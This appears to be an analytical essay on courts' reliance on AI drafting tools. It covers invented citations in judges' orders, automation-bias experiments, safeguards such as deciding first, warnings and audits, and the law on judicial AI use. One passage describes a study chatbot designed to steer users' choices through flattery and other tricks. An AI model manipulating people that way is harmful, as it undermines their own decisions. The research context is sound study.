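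### False citations from a judge and from lawyers

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge told a state investigator he had used ChatGPT for research, and that he, rather than a clerk or intern, drafted an order citing two cases that do not exist. He is the clearest example here of a judge who accepted a machine's output without checking it, but the two false citations don't show whether the tool also influenced his decision.

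False citations can also come from a party, because trial judges often ask the winning side to write the order for them to sign. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had prepared the order, and the trial judge had signed it.

A similar problem reached the Georgia Supreme Court in an appeal from a murder conviction. Chief Justice Nels Peterson said at the hearing that the trial court's order denying a new trial cited at least five cases that don't exist and at least five more that don't support the point they were cited for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) reports the exchange. The prosecutor replied that she had given the court a draft but that someone had since revised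 it. Peterson pointed out that the same nonexistent cases were in her earlier brief opposing a new trial. If so, the trial judge and the defence could both have caught them when they read that brief.

Lat (2026) writes in *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)* that opposing lawyers catch most AI errors in filings, but he also describes a Mississippi case in which lawyers on both sides cited fake cases. The judge disqualified the lawyers who had prepared the filings and two local lawyers who had signed them without reading them. She also fined the local lawyers $1,000 each. Judges who sign a false order rarely face comparable penalties, and Wingate's removal from a case is unusual. A lawyer therefore has a stronger personal reason to check a draft than the judge who receives it.

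### How AI drafts differ from other people's drafts

Judges relied on other people's drafts long before LLMs. Law clerks write memos that recommend an outcome, and they often write the first draft of an opinion. Appeals courts have mostly tolerated copying as long as the judge seems to have made the decision.

The leading American case is *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a sex discrimination suit. The trial judge told the parties that the plaintiff had won, asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings, let the city object, and then issued his own version. The Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt a party's findings word for word, but held that even such findings count as the judge's own and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

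The Supreme Court of Canada tolerated extensive copying by a trial judge in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013). The judge had copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' submissions, nearly all without attribution. The court held that copying justifies overturning a judgment only if it would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues. This judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, which suggested that he had considered the issues.

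These cases suggest that a judge can properly use someone else's words after reaching her own decision. The same reasoning would cover the judges who say they decide first and then ask for an AI draft. Like an AI draft, a clerk's memo or a party's proposed findings can leave things out.

The comparison fails when no one has read the file. If a clerk writes that eleven organisations are plaintiffs, a judge can reasonably suppose that she saw their names on the complaint, so he will probably check her draft for weak arguments rather than invented parties. This kind of review works well enough for human drafts but misses the sort of errors that Perplexity introduced in Mississippi. A judge can also ask a clerk where she found a fact, but if she got it from an AI tool, she may not know the source.

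AI use in chambers is also harder to see than a party's proposed findings. Everyone knows that the proposed findings are partisan, and the other side usually gets a chance to object to them, as the city did in *Anderson*. When a clerk or an intern uses an AI tool, the parties don't know, and sometimes the judge doesn't either. Neals believed he was getting a student's research. His ban on AI did not help, because a judge who thinks no one is using a tool has no reason to look for its errors.

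These rulings don't show that AI drafts are worse overall. Drafts by overworked clerks and self-interested lawyers also contain mistakes, and a good tool might make fewer of them. To find out, someone would have to compare AI drafts with ones written by people in the same cases.

### Office lapse or automation bias?

Neals and Wingate both blamed office procedure. If they are right, we can learn little about automation bias from their cases, because someone who uploads the wrong file has not accepted a machine's answer. A chambers that normally reviews every draft carefully could still make this mistake once, and the remedy would be better control over what goes on the docket.

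The intern in the New Jersey case may have relied too much on ChatGPT, but this is uncertain because people who write early drafts often expect someone else to check the citations later.

But both accounts come from judges explaining an embarrassing failure, and neither judge was under oath. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the judges signed the final rulings in both cases, and Arrington writes that Wingate signed the original restraining order. If a judge signed a flawed draft without reading it, the procedure failed at the step where he was supposed to review it. He may not have trusted the machine, or even known that a clerk had used one, but he trusted the clerk's text and became responsible for the machine's errors.

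An office lapse is a weaker explanation for Wingate's corrected order. His chambers knew by then that the first version had been full of false statements, yet they issued a replacement containing an invented case and later based an injunction on that replacement. Uploading the wrong draft can't explain this. But it is hard to believe that anyone in chambers still trusted Perplexity after the state's complaint. Haste or a wish to be done with the matter seems more likely.

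The Oklahoma judge fits the definition of automation bias best, since he used the tool and drafted the order himself. But we don't know whether he trusted ChatGPT too much or was in a hurry. The cause affects which remedy would work. A rule against docketing unreviewed drafts would have stopped the first New Jersey opinion, but it wouldn't stop a judge from issuing a flawed draft that he had reviewed and believed.

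### Why known cases can't give a rate

The Volokh Conspiracy credits its report on the Mississippi order to Damien Charlotin, who keeps an online database of cases involving AI hallucinations. Such a database shows what kinds of error occur. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it contains only errors that someone noticed, and nobody knows how many rulings judges have written with AI help.

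The errors that people notice are also not typical. Suppose AI contributed to 1,000 rulings, of which 20 cite an invented case and 40 give a piece of evidence the wrong weight because of a misleading AI summary. Suppose someone exposes 16 of the rulings with invented cases (80 per cent) but only 2 of those with wrongly weighted evidence (5 per cent).

| Type of error | Rulings affected | Share exposed | Known cases |
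|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Evidence given the wrong weight | 40 | 5% | 2 |

Anyone with a legal database can prove that an invented case such as *Cousins* doesn't exist. To prove that a judge gave too little weight to a witness because of an AI summary, a lawyer would need to know that the judge had used one, what it contained, and how the judge would have ruled without it. If invented citations were sixteen times as likely to be detected as badly weighed evidence, they would look eight times as common even if they were only half as common.

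It is usually impossible to establish even whether a judge used AI. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit reviewed a decision by a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI for some of his work on a Texas election law case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that Judge Edith Jones called it "uncertain" whether the case he described was the one on appeal. If an appeals court can't tell whether a judge used AI in a case after he has discussed his use with a newspaper, it is unlikely to be able to tell when he has said nothing.

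The losing side's resources also affect which errors are discovered. A partner at a large law firm wrote the CorMedix letter, and the state attorney general's office exposed the first Mississippi order. A tenant or a prisoner without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice that a quotation was false, or to persuade a court to correct it.

Evidence of an error can also disappear. Neals and Wingate removed their flawed rulings from public view so that no one would rely on them in future cases. The public can still read the originals because the lawyers who complained had filed copies. Smith wrote that the Fifth Circuit was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had done so.

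The lack of a proven case in which an AI summary led a judge to misjudge the evidence is therefore only slightly reassuring. If each such case had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, there would be about a 36 per cent chance that 20 of them had all gone unnoticed.

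## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance?

Several safeguards reduce over-reliance in experiments, but none reliably prevents it. Some judges decide before they look at the AI's answer. In the experiments most similar to this practice, deciding first improved people's first judgments but not their final ones. Warnings and citations to the evidence have some support, though the tests of warnings used tasks very different from legal work, such as classifying tissue samples or planning a trip. Hardly any of the experiments used judges, so a court that adopts one of these safeguards should also measure whether it works.

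### Deciding before seeing the advice

A judge who forms her own view before seeing the machine's answer can compare the two, and the answer can't anchor her first view. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this on simulated criminal cases.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain, most with no background in justice, each judged three defendants, reading seven witness statements per case and rating the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also gave an assessment, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it.

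In the third case, 66.2 per cent of the people who judged before seeing the wrong assessment got the answer right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw it first. But most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the assessment and confirmed or changed their answers. Only 43.2 per cent of them were then right, compared with 34.2 per cent of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

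Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's assessment and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a correct answer. Only 10 of the 74 ended with the AI's answer, so at least seven of the 17 must have changed to "medium". They seem to have compromised between their own view and the AI's. Similarly, a judge who plans to release a defendant, and then reads an AI draft that recommends detention, might impose unnecessary bail conditions.

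The second experiment gave 260 participants nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong in three of them. People who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were again more accurate at first. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who had seen the AI's assessment. After both groups had confirmed or changed the assessments, 31.3 per cent of those who judged first were right in all three cases, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others.

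An earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, had more encouraging results. Participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first or never saw it. This result combines cases where the algorithm gave good and bad advice, so deciding first may improve overall accuracy even if it offers little protection when the algorithm is wrong.

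One safeguard is for a judge in chambers to write a short provisional ruling before opening the AI draft. The main drawback is that she has to read the file, so the tool saves her only the writing. Agudo and colleagues go further and suggest that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and someone else resolve any disagreement. If the judge and the tool disagreed in 30 out of 100 cases, as in Dane County, a colleague would have to review those 30 as well.

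### Forcing a pause or a first answer

Software can also stop people from accepting advice immediately, a technique researchers call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first.

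| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Click, wait or answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Wrong AI advice shown immediately lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points compared with having no AI. With forcing, accuracy fell by 22 points, so forcing prevented a little under half of the loss.

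Forcing barely changed accuracy across all cases, which implies that it lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72 per cent to 67 per cent. People who resisted more of the bad advice seem to have rejected some of the good advice as well. Forcing might still be worthwhile in court if the tool's errors do more harm than its correct answers do good, for example by keeping people in jail.

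The three kinds of forcing worked about equally well. Participants found the tool more complex with forcing. The more they liked or trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A court that chooses a tool by asking judges which one they prefer could therefore pick the one that misleads them most.

It is less clear that forcing works on longer AI text. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review an LLM's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. Before accepting or rejecting the work, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

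According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". In the results, people who answered those questions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who considered changed steps, but not significantly less often than people who answered no questions. A further analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks links the questions about assumptions to lower accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues call this consistent with their raw figures, but those figures show the opposite, so there may be a reporting error. At best, the study shows that some questions reduce over-reliance more than others.

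A court could easily make its software hide an AI recommendation until the judge has typed a provisional ruling. But a judge in a hurry could type one word to get past this step, and she might come to resent it if she faced it fifty times a week.

### Explanations and citations

Explanations can help a reviewer find an AI's mistakes, but they can also make those mistakes more convincing. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and others in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of thinking a task through against those of relying on the AI. On this view, explanations reduce over-reliance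 when they make the AI's recommendation easier to check.

Suppose an AI memo recommends that a judge dismiss a debt claim as late. The explanation "the limitation period had expired" only restates that conclusion. If the memo instead gives the date of the last payment, 4 March 2021, and links to the bank statement, she can check the date in a minute. The link reduces the effort of checking, which is k in the earlier rule about when a check is worthwhile.

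In two experiments reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestions came with a full explanation, a partial one meant to make people work out the rest, or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but full ones reduced it more. In both tasks, people can check an answer fairly easily once they know where to look. A judge can't check an AI's view of whether a witness was honest so easily, and in that case a full explanation might only add to the pressure to agree.

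Citations to the record are the most promising kind of explanation for courts. Worledge and colleagues cite Fok and Weld (2024) and Kim and colleagues (2025) for the finding that evidence people can verify may reduce over-reliance, unlike explanations that only describe the AI's reasoning. Worledge and colleagues therefore built their Default Assistant to link each recommendation to passages in the file. The LLM tool checks debt claims against legal requirements when the defendant hasn't responded.

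In a trial by Worledge and colleagues, law students who used an AI tool that gave recommendations with linked citations were faster and more accurate than students without it. Everyone who had the AI also had the citations, so the trial can't show how much the citations helped. That would have required a third group with the same recommendations but no links.

### Warnings

A warning is the cheapest safeguard, and it has some experimental support. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to play the part of clinicians and classify tissue samples by colour. A supposed AI gave recommendations on 60 samples and was wrong on all ten samples of one type. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 per cent were correct, and told a third nothing about its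 accuracy.

In the second half of these trials, the group told "20 per cent wrong" made significantly fewer mistakes on the misleading samples than the group told nothing. The group told "80 per cent correct" fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either. This suggests that stating the error rate helps, but gives only weak evidence that the negative wording works better.

The students who were told nothing later estimated that the AI was wrong 22 per cent of the time, close to the true figure of 17 per cent. They seem to have noticed roughly how often it failed and still followed it. The warning may therefore have helped by reminding students to check the AI rather than by giving them new information. In a later experiment, Vicente and Matute gave a general warning about AI errors and added a group that worked without AI. People who used the AI with a warning still made more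 errors than people who worked without it.

The timing of a warning may matter too. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other tricks to steer their choices. Without warnings, participants followed its steering 71.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 53.7 per cent with a brief warning at the moment of manipulation and to 60 per cent with a briefing before the conversation, though the smaller drop could have been due to chance.

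When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed the steering 63 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate with no warnings. Each group had only 30 people, so this doesn't prove that the reply made things worse, but it is another reason to doubt that extra effort always improves checking. *AI Watchdog* also cites work by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies. The chatbot in *AI Watchdog* was designed to manipulate people, whereas errors in a court's tool would more often be unintended.

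A court could easily add a standard warning to the top of every AI draft, but judges would probably soon stop reading it. A note beside a particular sentence, such as "no source found for this date", would be more useful because it gives the judge something specific to check. However, the judge might then assume that sentences without notes need no checking, which would encourage omission errors.

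A court also needs an error rate to put in the warning. Williams cites tests in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries. These figures come from particular tools at one point in time, so a court would have to test its own tool and retest it after each major update.

### Accountability, training and time

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for their mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Judges are already accountable in some ways, because they give reasons and face appeals. But asking judges for reasons did not remove the anchoring effect in Rachlinski's experiment, and an appeal court can correct an AI error only if somebody notices it.

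A court could hold judges and clerks accountable for the checking itself by recording who compared each factual statement with the file. This would take time, and people could start ticking the box without opening the file. Spot checks of ticked items would discourage this.

Training should help judges recognise a tool's typical mistakes, but the trial of AI-trained physicians can't show whether it does, because it had no untrained group for comparison. Williams reports that New York requires AI training for its whole court workforce, and argues that legal institutions adopt training and checklists as substitutes for evidence about how tools fail. A court that can't train everyone at once could choose at random who goes first, then give trained and untrained staff the same closed cases with faulty AI drafts. This comparison would show whether the training was worthwhile and would add little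 to its cost.

More time probably also helps, though Rastogi's experiment with online workers gave only weak evidence of this. Worledge and colleagues offer a comparison from debt cases in Los Angeles, where court attorneys spend an estimated four minutes on each case. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court rejected none for the defects the researchers studied, although six had defects that should have blocked judgment altogether.

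Law students working without AI, who had up to ten minutes per case, rejected 73 per cent of the cases with such defects. They also had 80 minutes of training and a checklist, and knew they were in a study, so the extra time may not have been the reason. Their comparison included only 11 such cases. The court receives as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, so spending ten minutes on each instead of four would take its attorneys up to 3,000 more hours, which explains why a court might prefer a tool.

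### Planted errors and random audits

A court can measure vigilance by planting known errors in AI drafts and counting how many the reviewer finds, much as the experiments on wrong advice do. Suppose a clerk plants 20 errors and the judge finds 14, a catch rate of 70 per cent. If she also finds seven real errors in the same drafts, there were probably about ten, so about three remain. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Invented case names are easier to spot and would inflate her catch rate, so the clerk should also plant misleading omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a key payment.

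With only twenty errors, the judge's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. For a more precise estimate, a court would need to pool results from many judges or test each judge for months.

Planted errors might also make judges more careful, since people have more reason to check when errors are common. But a planted error could end up in a real order, as the unreviewed draft in New Jersey did. Using closed cases avoids this danger, though judges who know a case is closed may check more carefully than usual, which would inflate the catch rate.

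Random audits measure what happens in real cases. Worledge and colleagues did one for 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment without a response from the defendant. Three law students compared each file, about 55 pages on average, with the legal requirements, and the researchers took the majority view. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent of cases and awarded less in 10 per cent, and that 32 per cent contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

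Each student spent an average of 14 minutes on a case, so the whole audit took about 130 hours. A smaller audit can still be useful. If 4 per cent of judgments are seriously wrong, a random sample of 50 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the chance falls to 39 per cent, and finding none in the sample would be weak evidence that there are none overall.

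Unlike a database of known AI errors, a random audit can find errors that the losing side never noticed, including in cases where the defendant had no lawyer. But finding a wrong judgment doesn't show whether AI caused it. To estimate AI's effect on errors, the court could audit similar cases before and after it adopts a tool, or randomly choose which cases get AI drafts. Auditors should read the file before they see the AI draft, since the draft could anchor them too. The court must also be willing to reopen cases, or the audit won't help the people harmed by the errors.

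### A procedure for one AI-drafted order

Suppose a creditor sues over a debt in April 2025, and the law requires it to sue within four years of the last payment. The debtor says he last paid in March 2021 and asks the judge to dismiss the claim as late. The creditor points to a payment in June 2021, which would make the claim timely. An AI-drafted ruling would dismiss the claim without mentioning the June payment.

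| Step | What happens in this case | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reads both sides' papers and writes a provisional ruling with page references. | She finds the June payment on page 37 and notes that the claim is timely. | Tested on simulated criminal cases: better first judgments, no clear gain in final ones |
| The software reveals the AI draft only after she has saved her ruling. | She now sees that the draft would dismiss the claim. | Tested on meal choices: less over-reliance |
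| The draft carries a short warning with the tool's error rate. | It tells her how often the tool gets dates wrong. | Tested on medical images: fewer errors, but still more than without AI |
| The draft links each factual statement to the file, and she opens the links. | Page 14 does show a payment in March, so the citation is accurate. | Tested with law students on debt cases as part of a whole tool; separate effect unknown |
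| She lists the main points of the side that the draft rules against and looks for each one. | The June payment is missing from the draft. | Untested |
| She changes her ruling only if she can name the document or authority that justifies it. | Page 14 doesn't contradict page 37, so she denies dismissal. | Untested |
| If she is still unsure, a colleague who hasn't seen the draft decides the point. | She doesn't need this step. | Proposed by Agudo and colleagues but untested |
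| A clerk keeps her note, the draft and the final order for random audits. | An auditor can later see that the draft was wrong and that she caught it. | Audits find errors; effect on over-reliance untested |

The citation is correct, so checking it would not have revealed the error. The judge catches the error by searching the draft for the creditor's main points, a step that nobody has tested. Her provisional ruling also helps, but participants in Agudo's study often abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong one. The rule about naming a document is meant to prevent that. A court could test the rule using closed files and faulty drafts, with half of the judges following it and half reviewing the drafts as usual.

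A judge with thousands of open cases can't do all this every time. For an order that gives a party another week to file a brief, she could just check the names and dates. The full procedure makes more sense for an order that ends a claim or keeps someone in jail, where an uncaught error does far more harm.

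## What does the law require of a judge who uses AI?

In most courts that have published rules, a judge may use AI but must still make the decision and take responsibility for the entire ruling. Some courts also advise judges not to use it for legal reasoning or for drafting their reasons. The law clearly forbids a judge to let a machine decide a case, but this is hard to detect, because a judge who signs an AI draft unread may issue the same ruling as one who checks it line by line.

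### Duties that predate AI

A judge must decide the case personally, so she may ask a clerk for research or a draft but may not let the clerk choose the winner. She must exercise her discretion in each case instead of applying a fixed rule of her own, such as jailing everyone with a risk score of 6. She must hear both sides on anything that could affect the result. She must give her own reasons, so that the loser knows why he lost and a higher court can look for mistakes.

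A judge who accepts unchecked advice can break all of these duties at once. Suppose a tenant who has just found a new job asks for more time to pay his rent, and a tool recommends refusing because tenants with his history rarely catch up. If the judge simply agrees, the tool's output determines the outcome and the new job makes no difference. The tenant has had no chance to dispute the claim about similar tenants, and if the judge's written reasons leave it out, he may never learn of it.

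A judge can easily overlook the duty to hear both sides when using a chatbot, because asking it a question feels like looking something up. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* warns that a judge who gets information or advice from an AI tool may be relying on outside influences that the parties had no chance to rebut. For example, a judge who asks how long a knee injury usually takes to heal has in effect consulted an expert in private. She could avoid this by showing both sides the answer and inviting them to comment.

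A decision may be annulled if the decision-maker breaks the duty to decide personally. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that in a Quebec case in April 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan annulled an arbitrator's award that cited nonexistent precedents, probably invented by an LLM. Sheehan ruled that the arbitrator could not delegate his authority to a third party, let alone to an LLM. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker, so the ruling doesn't directly bind judges. The case was also unusually easy because the award had no real legal authority behind it. If the arbitrator had cited real cases and let an LLM weigh them, the losing side would have had little evidence that he had delegated the decision.

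### How deference could make a decision unlawful

Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, considered how English law might treat an official who defers too readily to a machine. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Kazim and Tomlinson found several existing grounds for review that could apply, though no court had yet used them against automation bias.

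| Ground | How deference could lead to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a relevant consideration | The official looks at the machine's output and neglects other facts that matter | She refuses a benefit because of a risk score and overlooks a doctor's letter |
| Relying on an irrelevant consideration | She uses the output for a decision it was not meant to support | She uses a score for missed appointments to judge honesty |
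| Fettering discretion | She follows the output without thinking | She refuses every application that the software flags |
| Failing to inquire | She doesn't learn enough about the facts | She reads a summary but not the file |

The ground of fettering comes from cases about people, including one that fits automation bias well. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court overturned the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. It did not matter whether the colleague knew more about farmland. By the same reasoning, an official who always follows a program acts unlawfully even if the program is usually right.

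Kazim and Tomlinson write about officials rather than judges. The English High Court can judicially review decisions by magistrates and some tribunals, but a party who loses before a more senior judge normally has to appeal. Many of the failures that justify judicial review would also support an appeal, for example if a judge overlooked important evidence or never dealt with one side's main argument.

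### Why deference is hard to prove

A claimant can sometimes win without proving that anyone deferred to the machine. If an official overlooked a doctor's letter, the claimant only has to show that the letter mattered and that the decision ignored it. Kazim and Tomlinson contrast this with a system that sorts cases by risk, in which officials decide against everyone in the high-risk group. The court may then have to determine whether the officials still used their own judgment. They are unlikely to admit that they didn't, so the best evidence would be records of how often they depart from the system's output. The government might not collect or publish such records.

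A court could misread even good records, because an official who agrees with a tool may have reached the same conclusion independently. To rule that out, a claimant would need decisions made without the tool, as in the Dane County randomised trial, and few public bodies have run one.

Proof is harder still when the complaint concerns a single ruling. Lee (2026), a Canadian lawyer, explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that Canadian courts presume that a judge has done her job, so the losing party would have to meet the test from *Cojocaru*, a case about copied reasons. Lee thinks a judgment written with AI assistance would probably fail this test. This seems too sweeping, because the court in *Cojocaru* held that copying most of a judgment from one side did not by itself invalidate it. A judge who reached a decision alone and then asked an LLM to write it up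 would have at least as good a defence.

Lee is more persuasive about detection. Judges in Quebec don't have to disclose that they used AI, so a losing party's only reliable sign of it is a citation that turns out to be false. An appeal is therefore a reasonable remedy when a judge cites invented cases, but a poor one when a judge accepts an AI tool's assessment of a witness without saying so.

A court could make deference easier to prove by keeping judges' prompts. Williams notes that New York's courts retain the prompts of judges and staff as institutional records, which are open to audit and disclosure. If a judge asked a tool who should win before she had written anything, the prompt would be strong evidence against her. However, a judge whose prompts look innocent may still have accepted everything the tool wrote. Judges may also object that their prompts reveal private deliberations,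 much as their notes would.

### Wisconsin's warnings

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and to driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and sent him to prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a secret formula and that he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case, not on how a group of similar people had behaved.

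The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. She may consider them when deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community, as long as the score isn't the deciding factor. She must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The court required written warnings in any presentence report that contains COMPAS scores. The warnings must state that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores compare the defendant with a national sample, and that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin. They must also state that some studies had raised questions about whether the tool rates minority defendants' risk too high, and that its makers must keep updating it as populations change. The court also wanted judges to know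 that the tool was designed to help prison and probation staff, not to set sentences.

These warnings identify real weaknesses, but they are of little practical use to a judge. None of them gives the tool's error rate or describes the kind of defendant whose score is likely to be wrong. In the experiment with tissue samples, the warning that clearly reduced errors stated that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong.

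The duty to name independent factors is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Most defendants with a high score have a long record, so a judge who was swayed by the score can cite the record instead. The limit on how judges may use the scores is similarly easy to satisfy, since a judge who decides that an offender isn't safe in the community will usually send him to prison. *Loomis* gives a defendant a good argument when a judge openly relies on a score, but a much weaker one when she relies on it without saying so.

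### European rules on oversight and scores

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override them. Other articles require providers to state how accurate their systems are, which would give European judges accuracy information that the Los Angeles judges lacked when they began testing their tool.

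Article 14 is weaker than it first appears because a provider only has to make awareness of automation bias possible, and a training slide or an on-screen notice might be enough. The article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness alone may achieve little, as it did for the students who classified tissue samples.

It is also unclear how much of judges' everyday AI use the Act will cover. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and a provider might argue that this covers AI-written chronologies, even though a chronology can omit a crucial event. Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends largely on what the provider built it for, so a judge who uses a general chatbot on her own laptop may have fewer of the Act's protections than one whose court bought a specialised tool. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk judicial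 AI from August 2026 to December 2027.

European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

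This reasoning is attractive to anyone worried about automation bias because it gives little weight to a human's formal approval of the result. But it would be difficult to use against a judge. The ruling concerned a lender's decision about a contract, and EU countries can pass laws that permit automated decisions with safeguards. Criminal cases come under a separate directive, and data protection authorities cannot supervise courts when they act as courts. The facts would often differ too. The Dane County judge rejected almost half of the recommendations of cash bail, while the lender refused almost everyone with a poor score.

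### A Colombian judge and ChatGPT

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court addressed a judge's use of a chatbot. The judge, in Cartagena, had ruled that a health insurer must waive charges for an autistic child's treatment, and his judgment included questions he had put to ChatGPT and its answers.

The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had used ChatGPT after reaching his decision and had not let it replace his own reasoning. The court told judges to be open about their use of AI, to verify its output, and never to let it interpret the facts, weigh the evidence or decide the case for them. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to prepare guidelines.

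The ruling supports the American judges who say they decide first and ask for a draft afterwards. But the court could examine the Cartagena judge's use of ChatGPT only because he had disclosed it in the judgment. If only judges who disclose their use of AI risk an appeal over it, careful judges will attract most of the scrutiny. Compulsory disclosure would reduce this unfairness if judges complied.

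### What courts tell their own judges

Courts have mostly chosen guidance over binding rules. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the Judiciary of England and Wales makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name and tells them always to read the underlying documents. The guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI, but recommends against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge can't verify independently. Its section on bias covers prejudice in an AI's training data, but doesn't mention a judge's tendency to accept what the AI writes.

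The duty to read the documents is a strong protection against omissions from a summary, but it also removes much of the reason for having one. A busy judge will be tempted to read only the summary.

American federal judges have had interim guidance on AI since 31 July 2025. The courts declined to release it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. The public knows it mainly from a letter to Senator Grassley by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). According to the letter, judges should not delegate core functions such as deciding cases to AI, should verify all AI output, and should take extreme care with novel legal questions. Both the person who uses AI and anyone who approves its use are accountable for the work. Judges should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

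Further federal guidance may follow within a year. Judge Sidney Thomas, who heads the federal task force on AI, said the task force has already prepared 30 recommendations, according to a Reuters report relayed by InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026).

California treats the use of AI to decide cases differently from its use in a court's other work. California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) describes a model policy that covers any use of generative AI by court staff, but covers judges only when they use it for work other than deciding cases. Each court may adapt the policy or ban generative AI. The state later adopted a non-binding standard for deciding cases, under which judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI output. This approach protects judges' independence, but the firmest rules apply where an error does the least harm to a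 litigant.

California judges may still face consequences for careless checking. At a conference covered in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026), San Diego judge Yvonne Campos said that in March 2026 an appeals court reprimanded a trial judge, in *Campos v. Munoz*, for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted. She took this as notice that judges could face discipline for signing unchecked AI work.

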